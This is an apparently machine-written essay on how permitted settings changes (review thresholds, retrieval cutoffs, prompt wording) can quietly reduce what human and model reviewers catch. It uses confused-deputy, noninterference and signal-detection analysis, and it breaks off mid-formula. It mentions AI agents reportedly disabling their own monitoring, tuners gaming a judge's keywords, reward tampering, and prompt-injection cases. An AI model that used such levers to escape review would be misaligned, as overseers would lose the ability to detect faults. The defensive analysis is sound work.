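# How permitted configuration changes can influence the oversight of AI systems

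## How a settings change can alter what reviewers see

Oversight of an AI system means checking its output and stopping or correcting work that fails the check. A system that handles thousands of cases a day (loan applications, support tickets, code changes, social media posts) produces far more than people can read, so its operators build an oversight pipeline, a series of steps for reaching a verdict on the system's output. The checkers may be people, called reviewers, or language models that check or score cases, called judges.

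Even if access rules prevent anyone from swapping the judge or rewriting the reviewers' rulebook without approval, an engineer, an automatic tuning program or the AI system itself may still adjust dozens of ordinary settings around those checkers. A configuration lever is a setting that a person or system may change within their assigned scope. Changing one can alter the verdicts without altering any checker, because it changes which cases the checkers get, what evidence comes with them, or how the cases look. An effect that reaches the verdict this way, rather than through the quality of the work, follows an indirect path.

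### From output to verdict

The pipeline has four steps. Selection determines which cases reach a reviewer or judge, and in what order. Evidence assembly determines which documents, logs or context accompany a case. Presentation covers the case's wording, format, order and accompanying explanation, and judgement produces the verdict. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), on running AI agents that write software, describes a typical layout in which automated monitors scan everything, a model judge applies a fixed rubric to cases in context, and people receive the selected cases and are responsible for the final verdict. It also gives a good reason for selecting cases. If every action gets the same depth of human review, the burden grows with volume until reviewers skim, queues stall or teams weaken the review requirement.

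A routing weight affects which cases are selected for review by setting how much a signal, such as a risk score or the type of task, counts when software decides where a case goes. A threshold then separates the cases that go to review from those that do not, so whoever sets the threshold also determines which cases reviewers know about. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has sold this step as a product, Amazon Augmented AI, which sends predictions to human reviewers based on a confidence threshold or a random sampling percentage. AWS's *Using Amazon Augmented AI for Human Review* gives the example of possibly unsafe images that go to a person when the image classifier returns a low confidence score. AWS closed the service to new customers in July 2026, but existing customers can still use it.

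Changing a retrieval threshold can change which evidence reaches a reviewer. Retrieval is the search through a document store for passages relevant to a case. Microsoft's *Troubleshooting and best practices for Azure OpenAI On Your Data (classic)*, the manual for a service now near retirement, describes the usual steps. The software turns a question into several searches and collects matching passages. It drops those that fall below a relevance threshold called "strictness", reranks the rest and puts only the top few into the model's prompt. The manual warns that the search may find the correct passage but the strictness filter may discard it, or the passage may rank just below the cutoff. Google Cloud's *Filter searches by document-level relevance* describes the same tradeoff, in which a high threshold returns fewer documents and a low one lets in less relevant ones. Both pages concern answers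 to users' questions, but the same kind of system can supply evidence to a judge or a reviewer. If the filter drops a relevant passage, they won't see it, and the case file won't show that it is missing unless someone logs the discarded passages.

The wording of the working model's prompt affects both its answer and how that answer is presented, including how long it is, how sure it sounds and whether it comes with a step-by-step account of the work. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of that account alone. Five language models judged restaurant recommendations as the account of how the assistant had reached its answer grew more elaborate, while the recommendation and the evidence stayed the same. The share of correct recommendations that the most susceptible judge wrongly rejected rose from 58% to 96%.

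A single setting can affect more than one step of the review process. For example, if a threshold on the model's stated confidence determines which cases are reviewed, a new prompt that makes the model sound surer also changes which cases reviewers see.

### Changing the checker, and changing what reaches it

Direct interference changes the checker itself, as when someone replaces the judge, edits its rubric or turns a monitor down. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports a case in which OpenAI's own agents turned down its internal safety monitoring. Indirect influence changes the checker's inputs and leaves the checker alone. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) makes this distinction for agents that learn by maximising a score. Such an agent may tamper with the program that computes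 the score or with the information that the program receives. In one hypothetical example of the latter, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving, even though the scoring program runs exactly as its designers wrote it.

Inputs are harder to guard than checkers because they are supposed to vary. A robot's camera image changes whenever the robot turns its head, and this is not tampering. Everitt and colleagues therefore count a change as tampering only when it pushes the relationship between the world and the observation beyond its "intended range of variation". This definition is useful for an oversight pipeline but can be hard to apply, since an operator may have written down a permitted range for the threshold but no intended range for what the reviewers see. Computer security has long studied a related gap between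 what a party is allowed to do and what it can bring about. In the confused deputy problem, a program with its own authority is led to use it for a caller who lacks that authority.

Some settings changes are hard to distinguish from direct interference. AWS lets customers update the instructions in the reviewers' interface at any time. If the new text changes what counts as a fault, it changes the standard reviewers apply, so the update belongs with direct interference even though it only requires editing a text field.

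Settings changes that affect oversight will often do so by accident, because someone made a sensible decision without working out its effect on oversight. *Queue & AI* (2026) models reviewers' time as the bottleneck in a workflow and derives a threshold below which checking a draft is not worth the delay. The threshold falls when errors do more harm or review works better, and it rises with congestion, so more drafts go unreviewed in busy periods.

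Optimisation pressure can produce a similar change without anyone deciding on it. Automatic tuners are already a standing part of these systems. Kleinkop et al. (2026), in *PromptOps*, tune judges' own prompts in a recurring loop. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a tuner whose score came from a judge. The score rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, largely because the tuned prompt had picked up keywords that the judge rewarded. The tuner had not been directed to those keywords, but mimicking the vocabulary was easier than doing the task more precisely. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed in toy environments that a learning algorithm can improve its results by changing the distribution of its own inputs, for instance by driving away users who are hard to please. A tuner that controls routing and has a target of few rejections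 could gain in the same way, by sending the judge easier cases.

The remaining cause is intent, where a person or an AI system picks the setting because of its effect on review. A configuration log doesn't show which cause was at work, since a threshold change from 0.80 to 0.85 leaves the same entry whatever the reason. The damage may differ, though. If a hurried engineer makes the change, reviewers miss whatever faults happen to score between the two values. An optimiser, or someone acting on purpose, can search for the setting at which reviewers miss the most faults.

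### Ten thousand cases a day

Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases a day, of which 100 are faulty. Software gives each case a risk score between 0 and 1, and human reviewers see those that score 0.80 or higher. At this threshold they see 500 cases a day, 70 of them faulty. To save money, an authorized engineer raises the threshold to 0.85, and reviewers now see 300 cases a day, 50 of them faulty. Both before and after the change, reviewers catch 80% of the faulty cases they see.

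| Per day | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 500 | 300 |
| Faulty cases among them | 70 | 50 |
| Faults found | 56 | 40 |
| Faults that reviewers saw and missed | 14 | 10 |
| Faulty cases that nobody reviewed | 30 | 50 |
| All faults missed | 44 | 60 |
| Faults found per review | 11.2% | 13.3% |

A dashboard built from the reviewers' verdicts shows improvement on every measure. Faults found fall from 56 to 40, so the system appears to be making fewer mistakes. Each review finds more faults on average, and reviewing costs 40% less. The dashboard leaves out the two rows that record the loss, the faulty cases that nobody reviewed and the total missed, because no one has looked at those cases.

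The yield rose because the 200 cases that dropped out of review had a lower yield than the old average. They included 20 faulty cases, of which reviewers would have caught 16, a yield of 8%. The average will rise in this way whenever the risk score is any good and the cut falls on the lowest-scoring cases. But 8% is still ten times the 0.8% that the same reviewers would get from cases drawn at random. The saving may still be worth it if 200 reviews cost more than 16 faults, but the engineer cannot make that comparison from the dashboard.

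Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. The evaluation data come from the same decision system that one wants to improve (D'Amour, 2025, *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*). Medical researchers have known it for decades as verification bias, in which estimates of a diagnostic test's accuracy can be wrong because only selected patients get the definitive examination (*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, 2026). The solution is to review some cases that the score did not pick. At Pinterest, risk scores raise or lower an item's chance of entering the daily sample but never exclude it, so that the resulting figures stay comparable when enforcement thresholds change (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*).

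Whether the settings change appears to reduce detection depends on which catch rate an operator quotes. Among reviewed cases, the catch rate is 80% before and after the change. Among all faulty cases, it is the share that reach review multiplied by that 80%, so it falls from 0.70 × 0.80 = 56% at the old threshold to 0.50 × 0.80 = 40% at the new one. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (Arslan, 2026) reports the same pattern in a simulated hospital triage run by language models. Limiting the auditors to one review per time step cut the share of biased decisions they examined from 100% to 65.6%. Their catch rate on the decisions they did examine was 81.6% with ample capacity and 85.7% under the limit, a difference well within chance. Overall, they caught 82% of biased decisions with ample capacity and 56% under the limit. The study used one small model and had only 70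 biased outcomes in all, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the arithmetic holds for any pipeline.

Reviewers with 300 cases may well be fresher than reviewers with 500. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) includes such fatigue in a simulation of people who approve or block an AI agent's actions, making them more likely to miss dangerous actions as their load grows. In the example above, fresher reviewers could not make up for the lower coverage (the share of cases reviewed), since even perfect reviewers would find only 50 faults at the new threshold, fewer than the 56 found before. But if reviewers had caught 60% of faults at the heavier load and 90% at the lighter one, they would have found 42 faults before the change and 45 after it. Cutting coverage can therefore raise or lower the number of faults found, so its effect needs to be measured.

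### How well a checker tells, and how readily it rejects

The 80% in the example is a hit rate. Counting rejection as the positive response, the hit rate H is the share of faulty cases that a checker rejects, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of sound cases that it wrongly rejects. Neither means much alone: a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect hit rate. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, combines H and F into two more informative quantities:

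d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so that z(0.50) = 0, z(0.80) = 0.84 and z(0.05) = −1.64. Sensitivity, d', measures how different faulty and sound work look to the checker. The criterion, c, measures how much doubt the checker needs before it rejects work, and is negative for a checker quick to reject and positive for a lenient one. The formulas assume bell curves of equal width for the two kinds of case, and they break down when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. The perception study *Rhythmic Modulation of Visual Perception by Continuous Rhythmic Auditory Stimulation* describes a common correction, which adds 0.5 to the count of hits and of false alarms and 1 to the number of cases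 of each kind.

Suppose the reviewers in the example wrongly reject 5% of the sound cases they see. Then d' is 2.49 and c is 0.40, at either threshold, because only selection changed. Now leave the threshold at 0.80 and change something else:

| Change, with 500 cases in review | H | F | d' | c | Faults found | Sound cases rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 0.40 | 56 | 22 |
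| Smoother presentation, reviewers more lenient | 67% | 2% | 2.49 | 0.80 | 47 | 9 |
| Missing evidence, cases harder to tell apart | 64% | 12.5% | 1.50 | 0.40 | 45 | 54 |

These shifts are invented to show the pattern. The lenient reviewers find nine fewer faults, but they also reject sound work less often, so the people whose work they check may well be pleased. Missing evidence makes reviewers overlook more faults and reject more sound work, which gives those people a reason to complain.

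A single settings change can affect both reviewers' sensitivity and their criterion. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which treats human monitoring as a signal detection task, lists poorly designed interfaces and badly presented cues among the things that stop people from noticing a problem, so presentation can reduce sensitivity. *LAAF* (2026) describes how review becomes a formality when reviewers are overloaded or the output is fluent enough. The criterion can also shift in an unexpected direction. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, giving judges a detailed account of the work instead of none moved their pooled criterion from −0.94 to −1.59, towards rejection. Accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.70 even though d' rose from 2.42 to 2.66, so accuracy alone would have suggested that the judges had become worse at telling good work from bad.

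*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which measured how readily 44 language models judge that an action is warranted, cautions that a criterion estimated from plain right-or-wrong labels depends on the mix of examples. In a pipeline, selection determines that mix. If the cases above 0.85 are more blatant than those just below, the reviewers' measured hit rate will rise after the threshold change even though the reviewers have not improved. H, d' and c are therefore comparable over time only on a fixed set of cases.

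Several kinds of evidence help show how often such shifts happen and how large they are. Security theory explains how permissions can fail to serve their purpose even when everyone stays within them, but it gives no rates. Experiments that keep the work fixed and vary one step of the pipeline can show whether that step causes a shift and how large the shift is, though mostly for artificial tasks and particular models. Records from deployed systems show which settings operators actually change and what was found afterwards, but they seldom include faults that nobody looked for. For a single system, replaying recorded cases under the old and new settings and sampling the unreviewed ones can help estimate how many such faults there are.

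## What the confused deputy explains, and where the comparison fails

The confused deputy takes its name from an incident in about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how a customer destroyed the company's billing records although every program followed its access rules. The customer had no right to write to the billing file, but a program with that right did so on the customer's behalf. An engineer who may tune a threshold but may not touch the reviewers' queue is in a similar position to the customer. The comparison explains how a permitted change can reach a protected part of the pipeline, but it helps much less in deciding which changes to refuse.

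### The compiler and the billing file

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. Customers who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare also wanted statistics on which features of the programming language people used, so its staff had the compiler record them in a file called (SYSX)STAT. To make this possible they gave the compiler a "home files license", which allowed it to write to files in its own directory. The billing records were in that directory too, in (SYSX)BILL. The loss then took four steps:

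1. A customer ran the compiler and gave (SYSX)BILL as the file for debugging output.
2. The compiler passed that name to the operating system and asked to open the file for writing.
3. The operating system saw that the compiler had the license and opened the file.
4. The compiler wrote debugging output over the billing records.

Hardy finds a problem with each obvious repair. The compiler could refuse file names in other directories, but customers had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse names in SYSX, but the programmers had written the output code before that name existed, and somebody with legitimate access to SYSX might want output in it. Refusing only (SYSX)BILL would leave the other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The output code was correct until the staff granted the license. To notice the change, they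 would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

Hardy says the compiler "serves two masters". It had the customer's authority because the customer ran it, and Tymshare's through the license. It was meant to use the license to write statistics and the customer's authority to write debugging output, but it had no way to indicate which one applied. Tymshare added a system call, "switch hats", that let a program choose between them. A request to open (SYSX)BILL on the customer's authority would then fail, as it should. But some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority, and some kinds of authority had nothing to do with files.

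Hardy's preferred remedy is the capability, an unforgeable reference that names an object and grants the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would give it another for the debugging output. Customers could not give it a capability for the billing file because they would not have one. The compiler would no longer need to interpret file names.

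Ordinary file systems instead use access lists, which record who may use each file. Miller, Yee and Shapiro argue in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003) that access lists invite confused deputies because a program receives the name of a file and the right to use it separately. In Hardy's case, the name came from the customer and the right came from Tymshare. The right is also ambient, meaning the program exercises it without selecting it. Miller and colleagues compare this to a door that opens for the right person without a key. Because the program doesn't select which right it uses, it cannot reserve one for billing and another for debugging output.

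*Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) illustrates the difference with two Unix commands that copy a file. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives the copying program two names, so the program must be able to open any file that its user can open. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the command shell opens the two files and passes them to the program, which needs no other access. Removing ambient authority still doesn't make a program safe. Miller and colleagues warn that a program that holds separate keys but tries them all until one fits can be confused just as easily.

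### Permission and authority

Miller and Shapiro also distinguish permission from authority, which is the distinction that matters most for oversight. Permission covers what a program may do directly to an object, while authority covers every effect the program can cause, either directly or through permitted interactions with other programs. In their example, Alice may read a password file and Bob may not, but Alice may send messages to Bob. If Alice sends him copies of the file, Bob has authority to read it without having permission. Hardy's customer was in the same position with the billing file (lecture, Aarhus University, 2023).

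An access list shows only permissions, so an audit of access lists can miss that someone has a great deal of authority. Miller and Shapiro describe two kinds of bound on that authority. One uses only the arrangement of permissions and assumes that every program might do anything its permissions allow. The other also accounts for how some of the programs behave, which takes more work but gives a tighter bound.

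An engineer who may set a review threshold can influence the router (the software that decides where each case goes), and the router can write to the reviewers' queue. Judging by permissions alone, the worst-case bound is that the engineer might be able to put anything in that queue. The bound is narrower once the auditor knows that the router only compares a risk score with the threshold. The engineer can raise the threshold to drop the lowest-scoring cases or lower it to add more, but cannot forge a case or remove a chosen one while keeping those that score lower. The engineer can still stop review altogether if the setting accepts a value above the highest score.

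### The same arrangement in an oversight pipeline

In an oversight pipeline, the caller is whoever is allowed to change a setting, whether an engineer, an automatic tuner or the AI system itself. The deputy is the program that acts on the setting, and the protected object is something the caller is not allowed to write to directly.

| Case | What the caller supplies | Deputy | Protected object |
|---|---|---|---|
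| Hardy's compiler | A file name | The compiler | The billing file |
| Routing weight or threshold | A number | The router | The reviewers' queue |
| Retrieval threshold | A number | The retriever | The evidence in the case file |
| Prompt wording | Text | The program that fills in the prompt template and passes on the model's output | The judge's input |

The router must have permission to fill the review queue, but the engineer doesn't need it. When the engineer in the earlier example raised the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85, the router stopped sending 200 cases a day to reviewers, a change the engineer had no permission to make by hand. Routing weights give finer control than a threshold. If the risk score adds up several signals and only one detects a certain type of fault, lowering that signal's weight can take those faults out of review while barely changing the length of the queue. An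 operator who treats permission to change the weights as equivalent to permission to change the threshold, because both are "routing settings", misjudges the authority that comes with the weights.

The caller can use the retriever's relevance threshold to hold back a genuine passage or let in weak ones, but not to insert a forged document. Hardy's customer had more power, since he could destroy the billing file. The caller's interference may be harder to detect, though, because a missing passage doesn't stand out the way debugging output in a billing file does.

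Prompt wording gives the caller the widest authority of the three because the caller supplies text that can change the model's output in almost any respect. The template is only text, so strictly speaking the deputy is the program that fills it in, runs the model and sends the result to the judge. That program should pass on whatever the model produced, since the judge would otherwise have nothing to check.

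Hardy's point about when the compiler became faulty also applies here. Suppose a team builds a retriever to answer customers' questions and lets several engineers tune its threshold for speed. A year later, another team uses the same retriever to collect evidence for a judge. The threshold is then part of oversight, although nobody has changed the retriever or who may tune it. A review of the new judge would probably not reveal this, because the judge and its rubric have no faults.

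Some levers reproduce Hardy's case exactly. For example, a retriever may let the caller choose which document store to search. If an engineer names a confidential store and the retriever opens it with its own access rights, the retriever is a confused deputy. Capabilities are the right fix, because the engineer would have to supply a reference that grants access to the store, and would not have one.

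### Why the router cannot simply refuse

Hardy's customer named a file they had no right to write to. Once the operating system could determine whose authority applied, it could refuse that request and still allow the proper ones. An engineer who changes a threshold, by contrast, is free to choose any number within a range, and the change doesn't specify a file, case or reviewer.

Applying Tymshare's patch to the router would stop every case from reaching a reviewer. The router would write to the queue on the authority of whoever set the threshold, and the engineer who set it has no right to write there, so every write would fail at 0.80 as well as at 0.85. The router has only one relevant right, to fill the queue, and uses it as its designers intended, so it is not confused about whose authority it is using.

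The harm is also different. Overwriting the billing file was wrong the first time it happened, but leaving a case that scores 0.82 out of review is not obviously wrong, since the router already left out cases that scored 0.79 under the old threshold. Nine in ten of the cases that dropped out of review were sound. The loss is visible only when the routing decisions are taken together.

Whether the threshold change counts as a confused deputy depends on the definition. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) gives four conditions: a user lacks a privilege, a deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy exercises the privilege as a result. If a settings change counts as a request, lowering the threshold meets all four, because the router adds cases to the queue that the engineer could not have added. Raising the threshold reduces review but does not meet the fourth condition, because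 the router leaves cases out instead of using its privilege to add them.

*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) instead defines these attacks by their outcome. Under its definition, a program is free of them if, for every protected location, either the attacker has no influence over what ends up there or the attacker could have written the same thing directly. By this test the raised threshold does count, because the engineer influences what is in the queue and has no right to write to it.

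Rajani and colleagues then prove that capabilities cannot prevent every confused deputy attack. Capabilities prevent explicit attacks, in which the attacker passes the deputy a reference to the protected object, as Hardy's customer did with a file name, but not implicit ones, in which the deputy already holds the reference and the attacker influences what it writes. In the smallest example, a deputy reads a true-or-false flag that the attacker is allowed to set, then writes 41 to a protected location if the flag is true and 42 if it is false. A router works the same way, except that it compares a score with a threshold instead of reading a flag. Capabilities would be enough if the deputy never obtained a reference to the protected object, but a router needs access to the queue to do its job.

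This definition has the opposite fault of being too broad, since it counts even a sensible threshold as an attack. Rajani and colleagues met the same problem with the compiler. In their version, the compiler writes the bills itself, so a customer who submits a longer program legitimately affects the billing file. They let designers endorse such influence, which excludes it from the definition. They also prove that tracking the origin of every value would stop all the attacks. Without an endorsement, though, this tracking would block every write the router makes, because each one depends on the threshold. The threshold is a clear candidate for endorsement, because the designers put it there for somebody to set. The definition therefore counts the same change as an attack before endorsement and as harmless after it, however many faults the change hides.

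### What capabilities leave unbounded

Capabilities are still useful in an oversight pipeline. They can ensure that only the router writes to the queue, and that a tuner with the right to set one threshold cannot use that right to edit the judge's rubric. They control which components may write to what, but they do not limit the total effect of a permitted write.

Making the capability narrower doesn't help much. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) note that a capability for a whole email service still grants too much, and they favour capabilities that apply to a single object for a limited time. A capability to change one threshold is already about as narrow as it can be, but that threshold applies to every case in the system.

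An operator could usefully rule out extreme values by restricting the setting to a range, say 0.75 to 0.90. But the effect of a change within that range depends on how many cases score between the old and new thresholds, and that number can change even when the threshold doesn't. If a new version of the scoring software gave 400 of the 500 reviewed cases scores between 0.80 and 0.85, the same permitted change would remove 400 cases from review instead of 200.

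Limits on individual settings also do not limit their combined effect. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) gives the example of two AI agents, each permitted to make one purchase, that together buy two of an item when the user wanted one. Suppose three teams control routing, retrieval and prompt wording in an oversight pipeline, and each may make changes that cause review to miss up to 10% of the faults it would otherwise find. If all three use their full allowance and the effects are independent, review finds only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 73% of the faults it found before, even though every team has kept to its limit.

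Surapani and colleagues describe a related problem in which an assistant permitted to read a calendar, a location history and an inbox can combine them to infer information that none of them contains on its own. They list limiting such combined effects among the main unsolved problems in controlling what agents may do.

Wei and Xiong propose granting agents permission for specific effects instead of access to tools. "Permissions name interfaces; authority describes consequences", they write, and in their model a grant would specify what an agent may read, disclose, change or spend. Agents that share a budget would reserve part of it before acting, so that together they could not overspend. Limiting effects is the right approach for oversight too, but it is easier with money, because the price of a purchase is known beforehand and nobody knows in advance how many faults a new threshold will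 hide. Wei and Xiong's guarantee holds only if each operation comes with a true description of its effects, and they have not measured how their model performs in deployed systems. For a threshold, someone would have to estimate the effect from actual cases and repeat the estimate when the mix of cases changes.

### Injected instructions and the Instagram accounts

Writers on AI agents in 2025 and 2026 have mostly used "confused deputy" for a different problem, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling a screening model to approve it. Language models do not firmly separate data from instructions, so David C calls them "inherently confusable"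 deputies and argues that developers can reduce the risk but perhaps never remove it. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) includes injected content in its definition of the term. *DelegateGuard* (2026) instead identifies the root cause as agents giving a subtask more authority than it needs.

Surapani and colleagues trace how this can happen. A user asks an assistant to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The assistant passes that request to a second agent that handles finance, but leaves out the restriction that the task was only to read. The payment service then receives a valid credential and pays. Unlike in the case of Hardy's compiler, the hostile request arrives inside a document, the model's response to it is probabilistic, and the authority is spread over several people and programs.

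The older meaning is also still used. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes an employee who can't access salary records and asks for them through an agent that can. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the caller is an agent that gets a more privileged agent to act for it.

A settings change resembles injection only when new prompt wording leads the working model to produce text addressed to the judge. Injected text is meant to cause a particular act that the user did not authorise, such as a payment, and a control outside the model can check that act before it happens. When a new prompt only makes the output sound more confident, the output contains no request to the judge, so a defender has no such act to check.

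The best-known case of 2026 involved no hidden text either. Attackers took over Instagram accounts, including that of the Obama White House, by asking Meta's AI support assistant to link the accounts to new email addresses (Krebs on Security, 2026). The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 20,225 people affected and date the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May. Meta's count could include owners who reset their own passwords, so the true number may be lower. In a letter quoted by SecurityWeek, Meta wrote that the assistant "functioned as intended" and that separate code had failed to check whether the email address belonged to the account. The programmer Willison (2026) remarked that the attack hardly qualified as prompt injection, because the attackers had just asked the assistant to make the change.

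Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* rightly treats the incident as a case of Hardy's problem, since each request named an account that the requester did not own. It proposes checking, outside the chat, that the logged-in person owns the account. The same check would allow a threshold change, because the engineer is properly logged in and has the right to change that setting.

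## Tracing indirect paths in a system's design

Since an access check would allow the threshold change, someone has to trace its effects in advance. Security researchers developed methods for a similar task in the 1970s and 1980s, when they studied how information could leak from a program that had no permission to send it anywhere. These methods require only a description of the system, so a team can apply them to a design document before the change causes reviewers to miss anything.

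### Confinement and noninterference

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who gives confidential data to a service program owned by someone else and wants to confine the program, so that it cannot pass the data to its owner. Even with files and messages closed off, the service could encode data in its bill, which the owner has to see. It could open and close a file in a pattern that another program detects by trying to open the same file. It could also vary how heavily it uses the machine, which changes how fast other programs run. Lampson calls the bill a legitimate channel and the machine's load a covert channel, meaning one that nobody intended for passing information.

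A threshold or a prompt is more like the bill than the machine's load, because it is supposed to have an effect. But unlike a leak, which needs a receiver who knows the code, a settings change affects reviewers whether or not they know about it. Lampson's remedy for both kinds of channel is to let the customer determine what goes into them, for instance by computing the bill from published rules. In an oversight pipeline, the people responsible for review would choose the threshold, so the engineer could no longer use it to influence their decisions. Lampson's less demanding alternative is to accept some leakage and limit its amount.

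Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, turned the aim of confinement into an exact requirement, called noninterference. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. To test this, take any sequence of commands, delete those that the first group issued, and compare what the second group sees in the two runs. In symbols, for groups G and G′:

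G :| G′ if and only if out(w, u) = out(P(w), u) for every sequence w and every user u in G′

Here out(w, u) is what user u sees after the sequence w, and P(w) is w with G's commands removed. The definition also applies to systems with manual parts, so the users can include human reviewers.

Let G be the engineer and G′ the reviewers. If the engineer raises the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 and a case arrives with a score of 0.82, reviewers don't see it. Without the engineer's command, the threshold stays at 0.80 and reviewers see the case. This pair of runs is enough to violate noninterference, and any useful lever would violate it too. A threshold change could satisfy the requirement only if it never changed the queue, and a prompt edit only if it never changed any output that reviewers see.

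Goguen and Meseguer also define weaker requirements that a pipeline could meet. Under channel control, one group may affect another only through a listed set of commands. If the engineer's only listed commands are the declared levers, nothing else the engineer does may change what reviewers see. This would rule out an undeclared timeout setting that silently drops slow cases before they reach the queue, but it doesn't limit the effects of the declared levers. A conditional version makes the requirement depend on earlier commands. An operator could use it to prevent a new threshold from affecting reviewers until someone responsible for review has approved it.

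Recent work on AI agents relaxes noninterference in similar ways. *AgentSecBench* (2026) makes an exception for explicitly permitted flows, and *PACE* (2026) uses a probabilistic form as a standard for comparison without claiming to achieve it. *Trident* (2026) lets untrusted content steer an agent's plan only through observations that count against a budget. A budget of zero gives strict noninterference.

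"Judgment integrity", from *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026), is the standard that fits oversight best. It requires an agent's decision about untrusted material, such as a review score for a paper, to depend only on task-relevant content. Under this standard, a prompt edit may change a verdict by improving the work, but not by making the same work sound more confident. The standard doesn't cover changes to which cases are selected for review, because an unreviewed case has no verdict to compare.

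### A matrix for the review pipeline

Noninterference defines what to rule out but doesn't give a way to search a design for violations. *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (Kemmerer, 1983) describes a method that works from an English description, a formal specification or program code. The analyst lists every operation and every attribute that more than one party can affect or observe, then marks whether each operation reads (R) or modifies (M) each attribute. A value that only decides which branch a program takes still counts as read, so a router reads its threshold even though the number never appears in a case file.

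The matrix below applies the method to a simple review pipeline. The router uses the model's stated confidence as one of its signals, the retriever bases its search on the model's output, and the log records the model's account of its steps. Entries in parentheses come from a later step.

| Attribute | Change weight | Change review threshold | Change retrieval threshold | Edit prompt | Run model | Route case | Fetch evidence | Review |
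|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing weights | M | | | | | R | | (R) |
| Review threshold | | M | | | | R | | (R) |
| Retrieval threshold | | | M | | | | R | (R) |
| Prompt template | | | | M | R | (R) | (R) | (R) |
| Model output | | | | | M | R | R | R |
| Log fields | | | | | M | | | R |
| Queue membership | | | | | | M | | R |
| Queue order | | | | | | M | | R |
| Retrieved context | | | | | | | M | R |

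Each lever modifies only its own setting, and reviewers read none of the settings directly. The analyst finds the indirect links by taking what Kemmerer calls the transitive closure. If one operation reads an attribute that another operation modifies, the first also depends on everything the second reads. For example, running the model reads the prompt template and modifies the model's output, which routing reads, so routing gets an R for the template. The analyst repeats this until no new entries appear. Here it adds six entries, four of them in the review column, which now has an R for every setting.

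The analyst can then follow each lever to the reviewers:

- Routing weights affect queue membership and queue order.
- The review threshold appears to affect the same two attributes.
- The retrieval threshold affects the retrieved context.
- The prompt affects the model's output and the log fields, which reviewers read, and through the output it also affects queue membership, queue order and the retrieved context.

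The four levers create ten paths, and five start at the prompt. A team that sees prompt edits only as a way to improve answers could easily miss that they also affect which cases reach review and which documents accompany those cases.

One of the ten paths, from the review threshold to queue order, cannot occur. The matrix includes it because the router reads the threshold and also sets the order, but the threshold cuts off the lowest-scoring cases and leaves the rest in the same order. Goguen and Meseguer had already complained that closures produce many flows that cannot happen but still need analysis. In Kemmerer's example, a small file system, he checked 28 combinations of an attribute and an operation that reads it, and only four were potential covert channels. In the others, the sender and receiver could already communicate legally, the receiver learned nothing useful, or the two were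 the same program.

An oversight team can similarly discard impossible paths and set aside those where the person changing the setting is also responsible for the review. Haigh, Kemmerer and colleagues (1987) applied both noninterference and the matrix to the design of a real system, the Honeywell Secure Ada Target, and compared their strengths, so an analyst can use both.

Kemmerer next estimated how much information each remaining channel could carry, and used the estimate to decide whether to block the channel, add noise to it or ignore it. In a secure network component, the worst channel could carry 5,000 bits per second and a typical one 20. For a review pipeline, the equivalent would be the number of verdicts or missed faults that a lever can change. The matrix does not show this number, because an R looks the same whether it affects one case a year or 200 a day.

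### Who gains from an indirect path

The matrix has a single row for the model's output, so it does not distinguish better work from work that only sounds better. A causal graph can, because its nodes may be properties of the output as well as stored data. It has one intended path and three indirect ones:

- lever → output quality → verdict (intended)
- lever → selection → verdict
- lever → evidence → verdict
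- lever → presentation → verdict

A prompt edit can act through all four paths. A change to the review threshold doesn't alter the work, so it can affect verdicts only indirectly, through the selection path.

The graph can also help predict what an optimiser will try to control. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, study graphs with a node for the agent's decision and a node for its utility, the quantity it maximises. They say that an agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if its decision affects its utility by way of X. Formally, the following must hold under every optimal policy:

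E[U(X_d) | pa] ≠ E[U | pa]

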